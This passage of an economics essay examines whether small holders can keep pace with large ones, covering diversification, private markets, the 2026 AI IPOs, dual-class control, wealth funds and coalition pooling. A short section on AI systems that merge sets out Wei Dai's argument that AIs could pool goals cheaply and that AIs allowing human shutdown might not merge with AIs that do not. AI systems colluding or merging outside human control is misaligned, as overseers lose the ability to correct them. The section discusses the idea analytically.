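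Gibrat's law might explain part of the increase, as *Size and The Growth of Firms* argued in 1965. If company sizes are lognormal, yearly shocks of about 24% would raise the top 1%'s share of sales from 60% to 80% in 59 years, without any advantage of scale. Shocks of about 33% would be needed to explain the increase in their share of assets. This calculation is rough because it ignores mergers and new companies. Most big companies have smaller shocks than these, so luck probably does not explain the whole increase.

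Concentration rose fastest in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s and in services, retail and wholesale afterward, a difference in timing that luck also does not explain. It rose more in industries where technology and fixed costs became more important, and output grew faster in the industries where concentration rose most. Growing economies of scale would explain all of this. If large companies had mainly gained by suppressing competition, output would probably have grown more slowly in those industries. Kwon and colleagues also found no long-term trend in profits as a share of sales, though they caution that concentration does not measure market power.

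The main objection to national figures is that customers often buy locally. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one bookshop, all with different owners. A chain then opens a shop in every town and takes half the sales. The largest firm's share rises from 10% to 50% nationally but falls from 100% to 50% in each town. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found a similar pattern in the United States, where local concentration fell as large firms expanded into more places. For retail, however, Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo used census data on what each shop sells and found that local concentration had risen almost in parallel with national concentration.

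Local figures are more useful for judging whether customers have a choice, but national figures are more useful for judging proportional influence. The bookshop chain's customers may pay less than before, but its owners control half of the country's bookselling, while no owner of a single local shop ever controlled more than a tenth.

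## Can small shareholders capture the returns of large enterprises?

If the bookshop chain sells shares to the public, people who used to own a single shop can buy some and receive part of the profits from all ten towns. Small shareholders can keep up with large enterprises this way without copying what they do. But this works only if companies sell their shares before most of their growth is over and the people who run them share the profits fairly.

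### How a shareholder keeps pace

Every ordinary share in a company earns the same amount, so a shareholder who owns 1% of every company receives 1% of all profits, even if one company takes over every market. The shareholder doesn't need to know in advance which company that will be.

The price of the shares limits what a buyer can gain. Suppose a company will earn $10 a share every year and investors accept a 5% return, so they will pay $200 for a share. A founder who paid $1 a share earns 1,000% a year, while someone who buys at $200 earns 5%. A small shareholder who buys on the market can therefore earn the same percentage return as other buyers, but not as much as people who owned the company before others recognised its prospects.

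### Why diversification matters

A few companies produce most of the stock market's gains. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), the economist Hendrik Bessembinder studied nearly 26,000 American stocks from 1926 to 2016. Together they earned their owners about $35 trillion more than Treasury bills (short-term loans to the government) would have. The best 4% of companies accounted for all of this gain, and the rest together only matched Treasury bills. More than half of the stocks did worse than Treasury bills over their lifetimes.

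These figures measure gains in dollars, so they give the most weight to companies that were already large. They still show how easily someone who owns only a few stocks can miss the best ones. Suppose 100 companies start at the same value, four of them grow 26-fold, and the other 96 don't grow at all, so the total value doubles. The table shows how likely an investor is to miss all four winners.

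| Companies owned, chosen at random | Chance of owning no winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 0% |

The average investor doubles their money in every row, so diversification does not raise the expected return. It does protect investors from losing much of their share through bad luck, which happens to most holders eventually under Gibrat's law.

Small shareholders can diversify cheaply through index funds, which own shares in hundreds or thousands of companies, but high fees would undo much of the benefit. Over 50 years, a fee of 2% a year takes about 64% of an investment's final value, a 1% fee takes 39%, and a 0.05% fee, which some index funds charge, takes about 2.5%. The typical fee for funds that invest in shares fell from over 2% in 1980 to around 1% in 2007, according to *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality* (Best and Dogra, 2023).

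### Do richer people earn higher returns?

Richer people earn higher returns on their wealth. Using 12 years of Norwegian tax records, Andreas Fagereng, Luigi Guiso and two colleagues reported in 2020 that the annual return on net worth was about 18 percentage points higher for people at the 90th percentile of net worth than for people at the 10th. Returns would not depend on wealth if everyone could invest on equal terms and chose the same investments.

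Much of this gap comes from debt. Suppose a family has a $300,000 house, a $290,000 mortgage and nothing else. If the house rises in value by 2% and the interest rate is 4%, the family gains $6,000 and pays $11,600, losing 56% of its $10,000 net worth. Such a loss is weak evidence about whether poor families can buy good investments. An earlier version of the study, which compared people by their financial assets alone, found a gap of about 3 percentage points.

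In an early version of their study of Swedish households, Laurent Bach, Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini found that the richest 1% earned about 4 percentage points a year more on their financial wealth than the median household. They found that most of the gap was compensation for risk, since richer families held more shares and less money in the bank. Risk explained only part of the gap in Norway, where richer people also earned more on investments of the same type.

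A small holder can earn the same compensation by taking the same risk, so this part of the gap is not an advantage of size. But the difference in returns still changes people's shares of wealth: if one family earns 7% a year and another earns 3%, the first family's wealth triples relative to the second's in 30 years. A family that may need its savings next month has good reason to accept the 3%. A long-lived group with few urgent expenses, such as a foundation, can more easily hold shares.

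American data show a smaller gap among people who are already well off. *Asset Allocation and Returns in the Portfolios of the Wealthy* (Balloch and Richers, 2023) used wealth managers' records on about 180,000 investors between 2016 and 2022. Those with less than $3 million earned 3.88% a year on average, and those with more than $100 million earned 4.33%. If this gap lasted for 50 years and nobody spent anything, the less wealthy group's share of the two groups' combined wealth would fall from 10% to about 8.2%.

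Balloch and Richers found that richer investors earned much more on alternative investments, such as private companies and hedge funds, but not significantly more on publicly traded shares. Alternative investments made up more than a quarter of the largest portfolios and less than a tenth of the smallest. Spreading money over many such investments seems to have mattered more than picking good ones. Once Balloch and Richers allowed for the number of investments of each type, wealth no longer had a statistically significant effect on risk-adjusted returns.

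The American stock market returned an average of 11.1% a year over the same period. Someone with $10,000 in a low-fee index fund therefore earned a much higher rate of return than the average investor with more than $100 million. Those were unusually good years for shares, and an index fund is riskier than a mixed portfolio. But the comparison shows that a small holder who can tolerate the risk does not need special access to keep up with the rich.

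### Economies of scale in managing money

Finding good investments takes work, and that work earns more for people with more money to invest. James Best and Keshav Dogra study how this affects wealth in the long run. If full-time research raises the return by 5 percentage points, it earns $50 million a year for someone with $1 billion, but only $500 for someone with $10,000, who would earn more from a job.

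In their model, each person divides their time between paid work and managing their own capital. A person who spends a fraction *e* of their time on management earns a return of

*p*(*e*) × *R*

where *R* is the return on perfectly managed capital and *p*(*e*) rises from somewhere below 1 to exactly 1 as *e* goes from 0 to 1. People start with different amounts of wealth but are otherwise identical.

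In the long run, a small minority in the model owns everything. Suppose people are content to keep their wealth constant if it earns 4% a year, but gradually spend it if it earns less. As the rich invest more, returns fall until full-time managers earn exactly 4%. People with less wealth can't manage it full-time, so they might earn only 3%, and they eventually spend everything they have.

In Best and Dogra's model, helping small investors earn better returns can leave capital with fewer and richer owners. If a job pays $60,000 a year and managing one's own wealth full-time adds 5 percentage points to the return, leaving the job to do so pays for anyone with more than $1.2 million. If cheap funds reduce that advantage to half a point, it pays only for people with more than $12 million. Best and Dogra acknowledge that other advanced economies adopted the same financial innovations as the United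 States without the same rise in inequality.

The model describes publicly traded shares poorly. Investors as a group earn the market's return before costs, so someone in an index fund gets the average without effort. People who spend time and money trying to beat the average must, as a group, do worse than it after costs. This agrees with Balloch and Richers' finding that wealth brings no clear advantage in public shares. The model fits private companies and family businesses better, because nobody can simply buy a small piece of all of them.

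### Companies that outsiders cannot buy

American startups generally raise money only from individuals who have more than $1 million, not counting their home, or an income above $200,000. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a "privatization of returns" in which more growth happens inside companies that most people can't invest in. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time of the essay.

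Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets, such as secret technology. A large investor can send experts to inspect the technology, but a small one has to guess its value and so will pay less for a share. Publishing the details would help small investors but also competitors. If a few people came to own nearly all wealth, companies would have even less reason to bear the costs of selling shares to everyone else. AI might reverse the trend by making it cheaper to value technology or to combine many people's savings.

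Two recent studies try to measure how this exclusion affects inequality. Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026), in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality*, found that wealthy Americans' yearly investments in startups rose from $0.4 billion in 2004 to $15 billion in 2022. By then their accumulated investments were worth $327 billion, almost twice what the same money would have been worth in the stock market. The average return was high because a few investments did extremely well.

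They then simulated what would have happened if these investors had earned only the return of the NASDAQ 100, an index dominated by technology companies. The excess returns on startups explained 26% of the growth in the wealth share of the richest 0.5% of Americans between 2010 and 2022.

This is 26% of the growth in the share, which is much less than 26% of the share itself. The excess in the researchers' investment data is only about $160 billion, or roughly 0.1% of American household wealth. Either the richest 0.5% increased their share by less than half a percentage point, or the gains became much larger when the researchers scaled them up to match tax records. The paper is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed.

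Gocmen and colleagues found signs that the process reinforces itself. When Congress expanded a tax break for investing in startups after 2008, new investors arrived, which raised the value of existing investors' stakes and led those investors to invest more. Some investors also did better than others year after year, which suggests that skill matters as well as access.

*Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist, 2026) estimates a much larger effect over a longer period. The richest 1% of Americans held 23.2% of wealth in 1979 and 35.8% in 2015. Over the same years, private companies' share of the value of corporate patents, after subtracting research costs, rose from 16.5% to 38.9%. In a model where only the richest 1% can invest in these companies, this access explains half to two-thirds of the increase in their share of wealth.

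That assumption probably makes the estimate too high, because pension funds also invest in private companies and so some of the gains go to ordinary workers. Private companies' patents also have no market price, so the researchers had to estimate their value from public companies' patents.

Letting small investors into private markets would not be enough to give them the same returns. If the minimum investment is $100,000, someone with $1 million can buy into only ten startups. If four in a hundred startups are winners, as in the earlier example, that investor has a 65% chance of picking none of them. Balloch and Richers conclude that wider access is unlikely to earn most ordinary investors more than public shares would, unless it also removes such obstacles. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest savings more freely, which would spread each person's money over many companies. They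 also suggest taxing public companies less than private ones, so that more companies sell shares to everyone.

### How much growth came before outsiders could buy?

Trammell and Patel used xAI as their example of a company closed to ordinary savers, but it has since become part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Anthropic went public on 19 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still private on 1 December and wanted to raise up to $20 billion from private investors before its IPO. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) lists the Japanese company SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX among those discussing the funding round.

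The table compares these companies with Amazon, which went public when it was very small. The 2026 values for SpaceX and Anthropic come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The figure for OpenAI is the valuation it was seeking.

| Company | Founded | Went public | Value at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1994 | 1997 | About $0.44 billion |
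| SpaceX | 2002 | June 2026 | About $1,770 billion |
| Anthropic | 2021 | November 2026 | About $1,100 billion |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Not yet | $1,250 billion (target) |

Anthropic was private for only two years longer than Amazon, but it was about 2,500 times as valuable when it went public. In 2024 the estate of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold roughly 8% of Anthropic to institutional investors for a reported $884 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from the private-share marketplace Augment. That price values the whole company at about $11 billion. Its value then rose about a hundredfold before the public could buy shares, though the gain on each share was smaller because the company issued many new ones. Another hundredfold rise would make Anthropic worth $110 trillion, close to the world's annual output.

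Anthropic's revenue also grew rapidly in its last year as a private company. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), but that was only about 1.5% of the company. These investors paid $83 a share, while people who had to wait for the first trade paid $111.50. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) puts the closing price that day at just over $97, so the first group had gained 17% and the second had lost 13%.

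So far, these exclusions have had little effect on the distribution of the world's wealth. SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth about $4.1 trillion at the values in the table, or about 0.8% of that wealth. A group that owned 10% of everything else and none of these companies would still own 9.92% of the total. Most savers with index funds have had a small stake, since Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic. The loss would be serious only if private companies came to produce a large share of all growth.

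If AI replaced most human labour, Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to owners of capital, and the largest owners to pull ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. In a later interview with Patel and Trammell, the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind argued that people may continue to pay extra for human involvement, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis in person. Wages could then remain a large part of income. Imas also said that economists lack the data to predict which outcome will occur. Trammell expects new automated products to attract most of people's spending, as they have in the past.

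### Profits without votes

Many technology companies separate control rights from cash-flow rights by issuing dual-class shares, which give founders more votes per dollar invested than other shareholders. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the shares but has about 60% of the votes.

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only one of them, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the rights of each class. The table lists the three classes that matter most for control.

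| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of the seven directors |

If someone bought every Class A share, they would own all the profits in the table, but the founders could still outvote them in every general vote. The founders own about 13% of the Class A shares, based on the numbers in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but their voting majority doesn't depend on this stake, and issuing new shares cannot dilute that majority.

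According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic wants protection from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it considers best for humanity. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has warned investors that its public mission may lead it to abandon profitable opportunities. Investors who only want money may dislike this, while those who worry about dangerous AI may like it but have no power to hold the company to its mission.

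Index funds also separate profits from votes, because the fund manager usually votes on behalf of the savers. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies. Some managers now let savers choose between several voting policies. This gives small holders some influence where ownership is widely spread, but none where a founder has a majority of the votes.

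A controlling owner can also take other shareholders' profits. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each. If it sells another 100 at $10, each original share is a smaller part of the company but is still worth $10, because the company now has the extra $1,000. This dilution doesn't harm investors. If the controlling owner instead buys the 100 new shares for $5 each, the company is worth $1,500 and each share is worth $7.50. The other shareholders have lost a quarter of their money. A controlling owner can do the same by selling the company's assets cheaply to another business they own.

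Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales estimated in 2004 how much such opportunities are worth. For about 400 sales in 39 countries, they compared the price per share that buyers paid for control of a company with the market price just afterwards. Control was worth 14% of the company's value on average, ranging from slightly below zero in Japan to 65% in Brazil. It was worth very little in the United States and Britain, where laws and newspapers make it harder to cheat minority shareholders. A small shareholder's proportional return therefore depends on courts and regulators, which a much richer majority might later be able to influence.

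### Public wealth funds

None of this helps people who have nothing to invest. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022, even through funds. A public wealth fund, which invests on behalf of a whole population, could give these people a share of profits.

Best and Dogra's model supports this idea. Having everyone study the same investments is wasteful, so the best arrangement in the model is for a few people to manage all the capital and pass most of the income on to everyone else. A large fund can also negotiate low fees and buy into private companies, as Abu Dhabi's MGX does.

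Norway has the largest such fund. It began investing the country's oil income in 1996 and now owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, although the country has less than 0.1% of the world's population. The fund's yearly costs are around 0.04% of its assets. The government spends part of the returns each year and does not pay dividends to individuals. In 2024 it refused to give the fund general permission to invest in private companies, so the fund would have missed most of Anthropic's early growth, except what it gained through shares in companies such as Amazon and Google.

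Alaska's Permanent Fund, which also began with oil money, pays a dividend to every resident. The fund is worth around $80 billion, or more than $100,000 per resident, but the 2025 dividend was $1,000. The governor cut the payment by about half in 2016 to help balance the budget, and legislators have since decided the amount each year. Alaskans cannot sell their part of the fund or vote its shares, so they depend on politicians much as small shareholders depend on a founder.

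One reason to give people their own shares, according to Imas, is that a government can stop a payment more easily than it can take back property. But it is hard to decide which shares to give. If a government picked Anthropic and an unknown robotics company later took its place, people would be left with little. A fund that owns every listed company largely avoids this risk, although it may still buy a new winner late.

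Such a fund also needs money to start with. To pay every American $10,000 a year from a 4% return, it would need $250,000 per person, or about $85 trillion, which is roughly half of all American household wealth. Norway and Alaska used oil revenue to build their funds. Trammell suggests that a government raise the money with a broad tax and buy shares at the market price, which avoids singling out one famous company for seizure. Buying early would cost less than waiting until share prices reflected the profits from automation.

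A fund large enough to replace wages would own so much of every company that the government could choose most of the directors. Norway avoids this by limiting its fund to 10% of any one company. A much larger fund could let citizens direct its votes or give them up, but giving them up would leave the other shareholders with even more control.

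## Can small groups recover the advantages of scale by pooling?

A public wealth fund pools the money of a whole population, but it mostly buys small stakes in companies that other people run. Small holders can also pool their resources to run something large themselves. Suppose 50 holders with 1 unit each compete against a single holder with 50, and the scale exponent is 2. If the small holders act separately, they get only 2% of the outcome between them. If they act as one, they get half, which is proportional to their holdings. However, it is difficult to get 50 holders to act as one and to keep doing so.

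### A project that needs every member

Suppose three holders with 40 each are considering a project that costs 100 and pays 200. Any two of them have only 80 between them, so all three have to take part. Together they would start with 120, pay 100, receive 200 and finish with 220, a gain of 100, or about 33 each if they share it equally.

Any of the three can hold out for more. If one demands 80 of the gain, the other two still do better by accepting 10 each than by giving up the project. But all three can reason this way, and if each insists on 40, their demands add up to 120 and the project fails.

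Game theorists use the core to describe which agreements are stable. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) defines it as the set of payoffs that no coalition can improve on by leaving. Here all three holders must pool to gain anything, so any division of the 100 in which nobody loses is in the core, even 98, 1 and 1. The Shapley value gives each holder about 33.

A fourth holder with 40 would end the holdouts, since any three could then pay for the project. But no division would be stable. If three agree to take 33 each, the fourth can offer to replace one of them and accept only 10, which leaves 45 for each of the other two. The holder who was replaced can then make a similar offer, and so on. Serrano describes the same problem among three voters when any two can take the whole prize.

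### When a stable division exists

What matters is how much each new member adds. With three holders of 40, the first two add nothing and the third adds 100. With four, the third adds 100 and the fourth adds nothing. A game is convex if a member never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. In symbols, *v*(*S*) is what coalition *S* can get by itself, and for every member *i* outside *S* and every coalition *T* inside *S*,

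*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ≥ *v*(*T* with *i*) − *v*(*T*)

Lloyd Shapley proved in *Cores of Convex Games* that a convex game, in which a member adds more to a larger coalition, always has a stable division, and that the Shapley value is one. Increasing returns therefore make a coalition easier to hold together. Suppose one member can earn 10, two can earn 40 and three can earn 90. If all three take 30 each, nobody wants to leave, because a pair would get only 20 each. If three could earn only 50, an equal division would give each less than 17, and any two would do better by leaving and taking 20 each.

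Moldovanu and Winter (1994), in *Core implementation and increasing returns to scale for cooperation*, asked whether people would reach a stable division by themselves. In their model, someone proposes a coalition and a division, the members answer in turn, and anyone who refuses makes the next proposal. If the players don't base their moves on what happened earlier, bargaining in the whole group and in every smaller group within it is certain to end in the core only when the game is convex. In that case, they need no arbitrator. But the model assumes that players lose nothing by delaying and can rely on any agreement they reach.

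A stable division may still be very unequal. When value grows with the square of mass, as in Wei Dai's black-hole example, holders with 1 and 99 units of mass can produce 10,000 together. In the core, the small holder receives between 1, which is what it could produce alone, and 199, or 0.01% to 1.99% of the total.

Increasing returns can also give small holders a reason to join a large one instead of each other. Suppose three holders have 60, 20 and 20, and each produces the square of what it has. If the two small holders combine, their total output rises from 800 to 1,600. If one of them joins the large holder instead, the total output of those two rises from 4,000 to 6,400. The large holder can therefore offer a small one much more than the other small one can.

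In a contest for a fixed total, the small holders have more reason to combine with each other. With the same resources and an exponent of 2, they raise their joint share from 18% to 31% by combining, as in the earlier example of 40 units against 60. The large holder and one small holder would gain only about 3 points by combining, because they already have 91% between them.

### Free riding

A pool can also fail because its members hope that others will pay. Suppose four people each hold 40 and want a flood barrier that costs 100 and would protect them all. Any three could pay for it, so each would like the other three to do so. Free riding is the main danger when a project can go ahead without some members, while holding out is the main danger when it needs all of them.

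The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that, because of free riding, "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Each member's contribution makes less difference in a larger group, and each member gets a smaller share of any prize the group must divide. Critics such as Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell replied that his argument fails under close technical analysis. They and others noted that the second reason does not apply if everyone in the group can enjoy the whole prize, as with a new park.

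*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) goes further, showing that large groups can do better even when they have to divide the prize. A small group needs a lot of effort from each member, and each additional hour is usually harder to give than the last. Someone can spare one evening a week more easily than a fifth. The parameter α measures how quickly this burden grows. When members double their effort, the burden of the next hour rises by about 41% if α is 0.5, doubles if α is 1, and quadruples if α is 2.

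The table applies a simple version of their model to a group of 80 people competing against a group of 10. Each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and every member decides alone how much to contribute.

| α | Large group's chance if the winners divide the prize | Large group's chance if every winner enjoys all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 74% |
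| 2 | 67% | 80% |

Olson's claim holds in only one of the six cases, but the large group never reaches 89%, its share of the people. So free riding reduces the potential gains from pooling even where it doesn't favour small groups. Esteban and Ray expect rising costs to matter most for poor people, who contribute time and find it hard to borrow. Rich people can contribute money, so they have more reason to form small, narrow lobbies.

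In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study projects that succeed only if enough members take part. If the required number grows more slowly than *n*^(2/3), where *n* is the size of the group, very large groups are almost certain to succeed even without an organiser, and if it grows faster, they are almost certain to fail. When a group grows from 1,000 people to a million, *n*^(2/3) rises a hundredfold, but the number needed for a project that always requires 5% of the members rises a thousandfold, so such a project is almost certain to fail in very large groups.

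An organiser can help by asking who is willing to take part. If enough people volunteer, the organiser picks the required number at random. If too few do, the organiser asks nobody to do anything, so no effort is wasted. Battaglini and Palfrey find that this works almost as well as the best method that uses no payments or compulsion, and that it can greatly help groups with thousands of members. With tens of millions of members, it works little better than having no organisation, and they conclude that societies of that size need a government that can compel people to contribute.

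In *Group Size and Collective Action*, Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal studied 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that monitored their shared forests. Medium-sized villages did much better than small or large ones. With so few villages, the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a group can be too small to pay for a guard or too large to make everyone contribute.

### Betrayal after victory

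Members who win together may turn on each other afterwards. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model this among people with unequal power in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006). Any coalition with more than half of the remaining power can permanently exclude everyone else. The final coalition divides the prize in proportion to its members' power, and earlier promises about the division are not binding.

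A coalition of two members with unequal power cannot last, because the stronger will exclude the weaker. The same threat can hold a coalition of three together. Suppose the members' powers are 3, 4 and 5. Any two could exclude the third, but the stronger of those two would then exclude the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to take part, and all three stay.

| Powers of the holders | Final coalition |
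|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 |

In the second row, the holder of 10 is stronger than any two of the others combined, so nobody can safely join it. The other three have 12 between them and exclude it, so it gets nothing despite having 45% of the power. In the third row, the holders of 2, 4 and 7 could also defeat the holder of 10 together, but the holder of 7 would then exclude the other two.

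A strong holder may therefore gain by giving up some of its power. If the holder of 10 in the second row cut its power to 4.5, the holders of 3 and 4 would rather join with it than with the holder of 5, because each would get a slightly larger share. The former holder of 10 would then receive 39% of the prize instead of nothing, unless the holder of 5 also gave up some power.

Pools of nearly equal members are stable only at certain sizes, such as 3, 7 and 15. Three members of a group of four can safely exclude the fourth. In a group of seven, a majority of four, five or six would later shrink to three, so the members who expect to be dropped refuse to join it. If the group of seven admits an eighth member, any seven of them can exclude the remaining one.

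In another paper, Acemoglu and colleagues cite Gordon Tullock's view that a military junta tends to shrink until one man is left. Their model suggests that the junta may stop shrinking at three members, though perhaps not for long. Caesar, Pompey and Crassus dominated Roman politics together from about 60 BC. Crassus died in 53 BC, and four years later Caesar and Pompey were at war.

The danger is much smaller where courts enforce agreements, because a business partner who takes everyone else's share can expect a lawsuit. Countries that pool their weapons, or factions that seize a government, have no such protection.

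### Agreeing on how to use the winnings

Even loyal members may want different things. Christiano lists several ways for people to pool resources without agreeing on how the resources are finally used. The simplest is to divide what the pool earns. The three holders of 40 could take 73 each and spend it as they liked. This works for money but not for something indivisible, such as control of a government.

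People can also hold a lottery. If the 50 small holders in the first example pool their resources and draw lots for control, the winner can use all 50 units for a single purpose. Each has a 2% chance of controlling half of the outcome, which on average is the same 1% as before. Nobody has to compromise, but 49 of them end up with nothing. Christiano suggests they could gather resources now and draw lots much later, when they may be wiser. They could also bargain before the draw, for example by agreeing that the winner must leave each loser enough to live on.

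Members can also vote to forbid particular uses, leave some decisions to specialists, or rely on someone they all trust. Christiano thinks such arrangements work much better among people who have similar preferences, or who at least trust each other not to demand concessions by threatening harm. Lotteries for large stakes may still fail, because the losers have a strong incentive to dispute the result and the winner may need the whole pool's power to enforce it.

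### AI systems that merge

Wei Dai has long suspected that AI systems could pool more completely than people. In *trade or merge?* (2008), he noted that companies that want to cooperate face bargaining costs if they trade and management costs if they merge, much as Coase described. Two AIs might avoid most of these costs by building a third that pursues a combination of their goals. If one AI's goal was to make paperclips and the other's was to make staples, they could build an AI that made six paperclips for every four staples. They would have to bargain over the ratio, but afterwards neither would need to monitor the other.

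To make AI safer, many researchers want AI systems to let people shut them down or change how they work. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai argued that such a system probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't allow this, since people could then alter the merged system's aims. If merging is a large advantage, AIs that stay under human control would have to compete without it.

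A later post, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, objects that AIs may not have explicit goals that anyone could combine. It compares AIs reading each other's code to people looking at each other's brain scans. The objection is strong for systems like today's language models, because nobody can read their aims off their parameters. It is weaker for copies of a single model, which may have similar aims without merging them. An AI developer with many copies could then have a united coalition from the start, while its human competitors were still negotiating.

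### Aircraft, particle physics and vaccines

Airbus is probably the best-known successful pool. French and German companies founded it in 1970, and Spanish and British ones joined later, because none of them could match Boeing alone. It first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, and in 2025 it delivered 793 to Boeing's 600. European governments also helped by lending it money on terms that the World Trade Organization partly judged to be illegal subsidies, though it also ruled against some of Boeing's subsidies. The partnership also caused problems. In 2006, wiring for the A380 did not fit because factories in Germany and France were using different versions of the same design software. This delayed the aircraft by about two years and cost Airbus roughly €5 billion in expected profits.

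CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, avoids many disputes because its members mainly want knowledge, which all of them can use at once. Its 25 member countries pay roughly in proportion to national income. Germany pays around a fifth of the budget, but every country has one vote, so small countries have more than a proportional say. Together the members built the Large Hadron Collider for more than 4 billion Swiss francs, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. The United States had started a larger collider but cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion.

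Buyers can also pool. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the European Union ordered vaccines for its 27 member countries and offered each a share based on population. Malta got the same price as Germany. The EU paid about $2.15 per dose of AstraZeneca's vaccine, according to a price list that a Belgian minister published by mistake, while South Africa faced a price of $5.25. Part of the difference may reflect the EU's advance payments towards production. But joint buying was slow. By the end of March 2021, about 12% of people in the EU had received a first dose, compared with about 46% in Britain, which had begun negotiating earlier. Britain also approved vaccines faster and delayed second doses, and AstraZeneca delivered far less to the EU than it had promised.

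### Do mergers deliver the savings?

A merger is the most complete form of pooling, and companies usually justify it by promising savings. McKinsey consultants reported in 2004 that about 60% of the mergers they studied came close to the planned cost savings, while in around a quarter, managers had overestimated the savings by at least 25%. Plans to increase revenue did worse, with about 70% falling short.

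Independent studies find smaller gains. Stuart Craig, Matthew Grennan and Ashley Swanson examined the purchase orders of American hospitals from 2009 to 2015. Hospitals bought by another hospital group later saved an average of 1.5% on supplies, or $176,000 a year, but the evidence that the buyers saved anything was mixed. Bruce Blonigen and Justin Pierce found in 2016 that mergers between American manufacturers widened the gap between prices and costs but had no clear average effect on productivity. The merged firms seem to have gained more from market power than from efficiency, which may be enough for a holder that only wants a larger share.

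### Shared computing for AI in Europe

European countries are trying to pool computing power through EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU and more than 30 countries. Its most powerful machine, JUPITER, opened in Germany in September 2025, cost about €500 million and has around 24,000 Nvidia chips. That year, xAI had about 200,000 chips at its data centre in Memphis. JUPITER's users also have to share it, whereas a company can give one training run most of its chips for months.

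The partnership has also chosen 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries, which give small companies and researchers access to computing power and advice. Spreading them out helps keep many governments willing to pay, but it gives up some of the advantage of pooling. If output grows with the square of compute, as in Epoch AI's argument, 19 equal centres that each train their own model together produce a nineteenth of what one combined centre would. The loss is much smaller if they share models, and many of their users don't need to train a large model.

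The EU plans to support up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, through a €20 billion fund. By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 possible sites. In early 2026 the EU changed the partnership's rules to allow such projects. Governments can agree in principle to pool resources, but they still have to choose a few sites and reject the rest.

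### Where the law forbids pooling

A company with half of a market can charge the same price in all its shops, but ten companies with 5% each break competition law in most countries if they agree on a price. The law protects customers, but it also stops small firms from copying what a large firm does internally.

Governments allow some exceptions. American farmers have been able to sell their crops jointly through cooperatives since 1922. In the EU, companies can normally buy supplies together if their combined share is at most 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. Joint research is usually legal too, especially if the partners could not have done the research separately.

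Mergers face similar limits. In 2019 the European Commission stopped Siemens and Alstom from combining their train businesses. The companies had argued that they needed the merger to match the Chinese manufacturer CRRC, which was larger than both together. The Commission expected the merger to raise prices for European railways and thought CRRC was unlikely to compete in Europe soon. In 2021 Alstom bought the train business of the Canadian company Bombardier, after agreeing to sell some factories and products.
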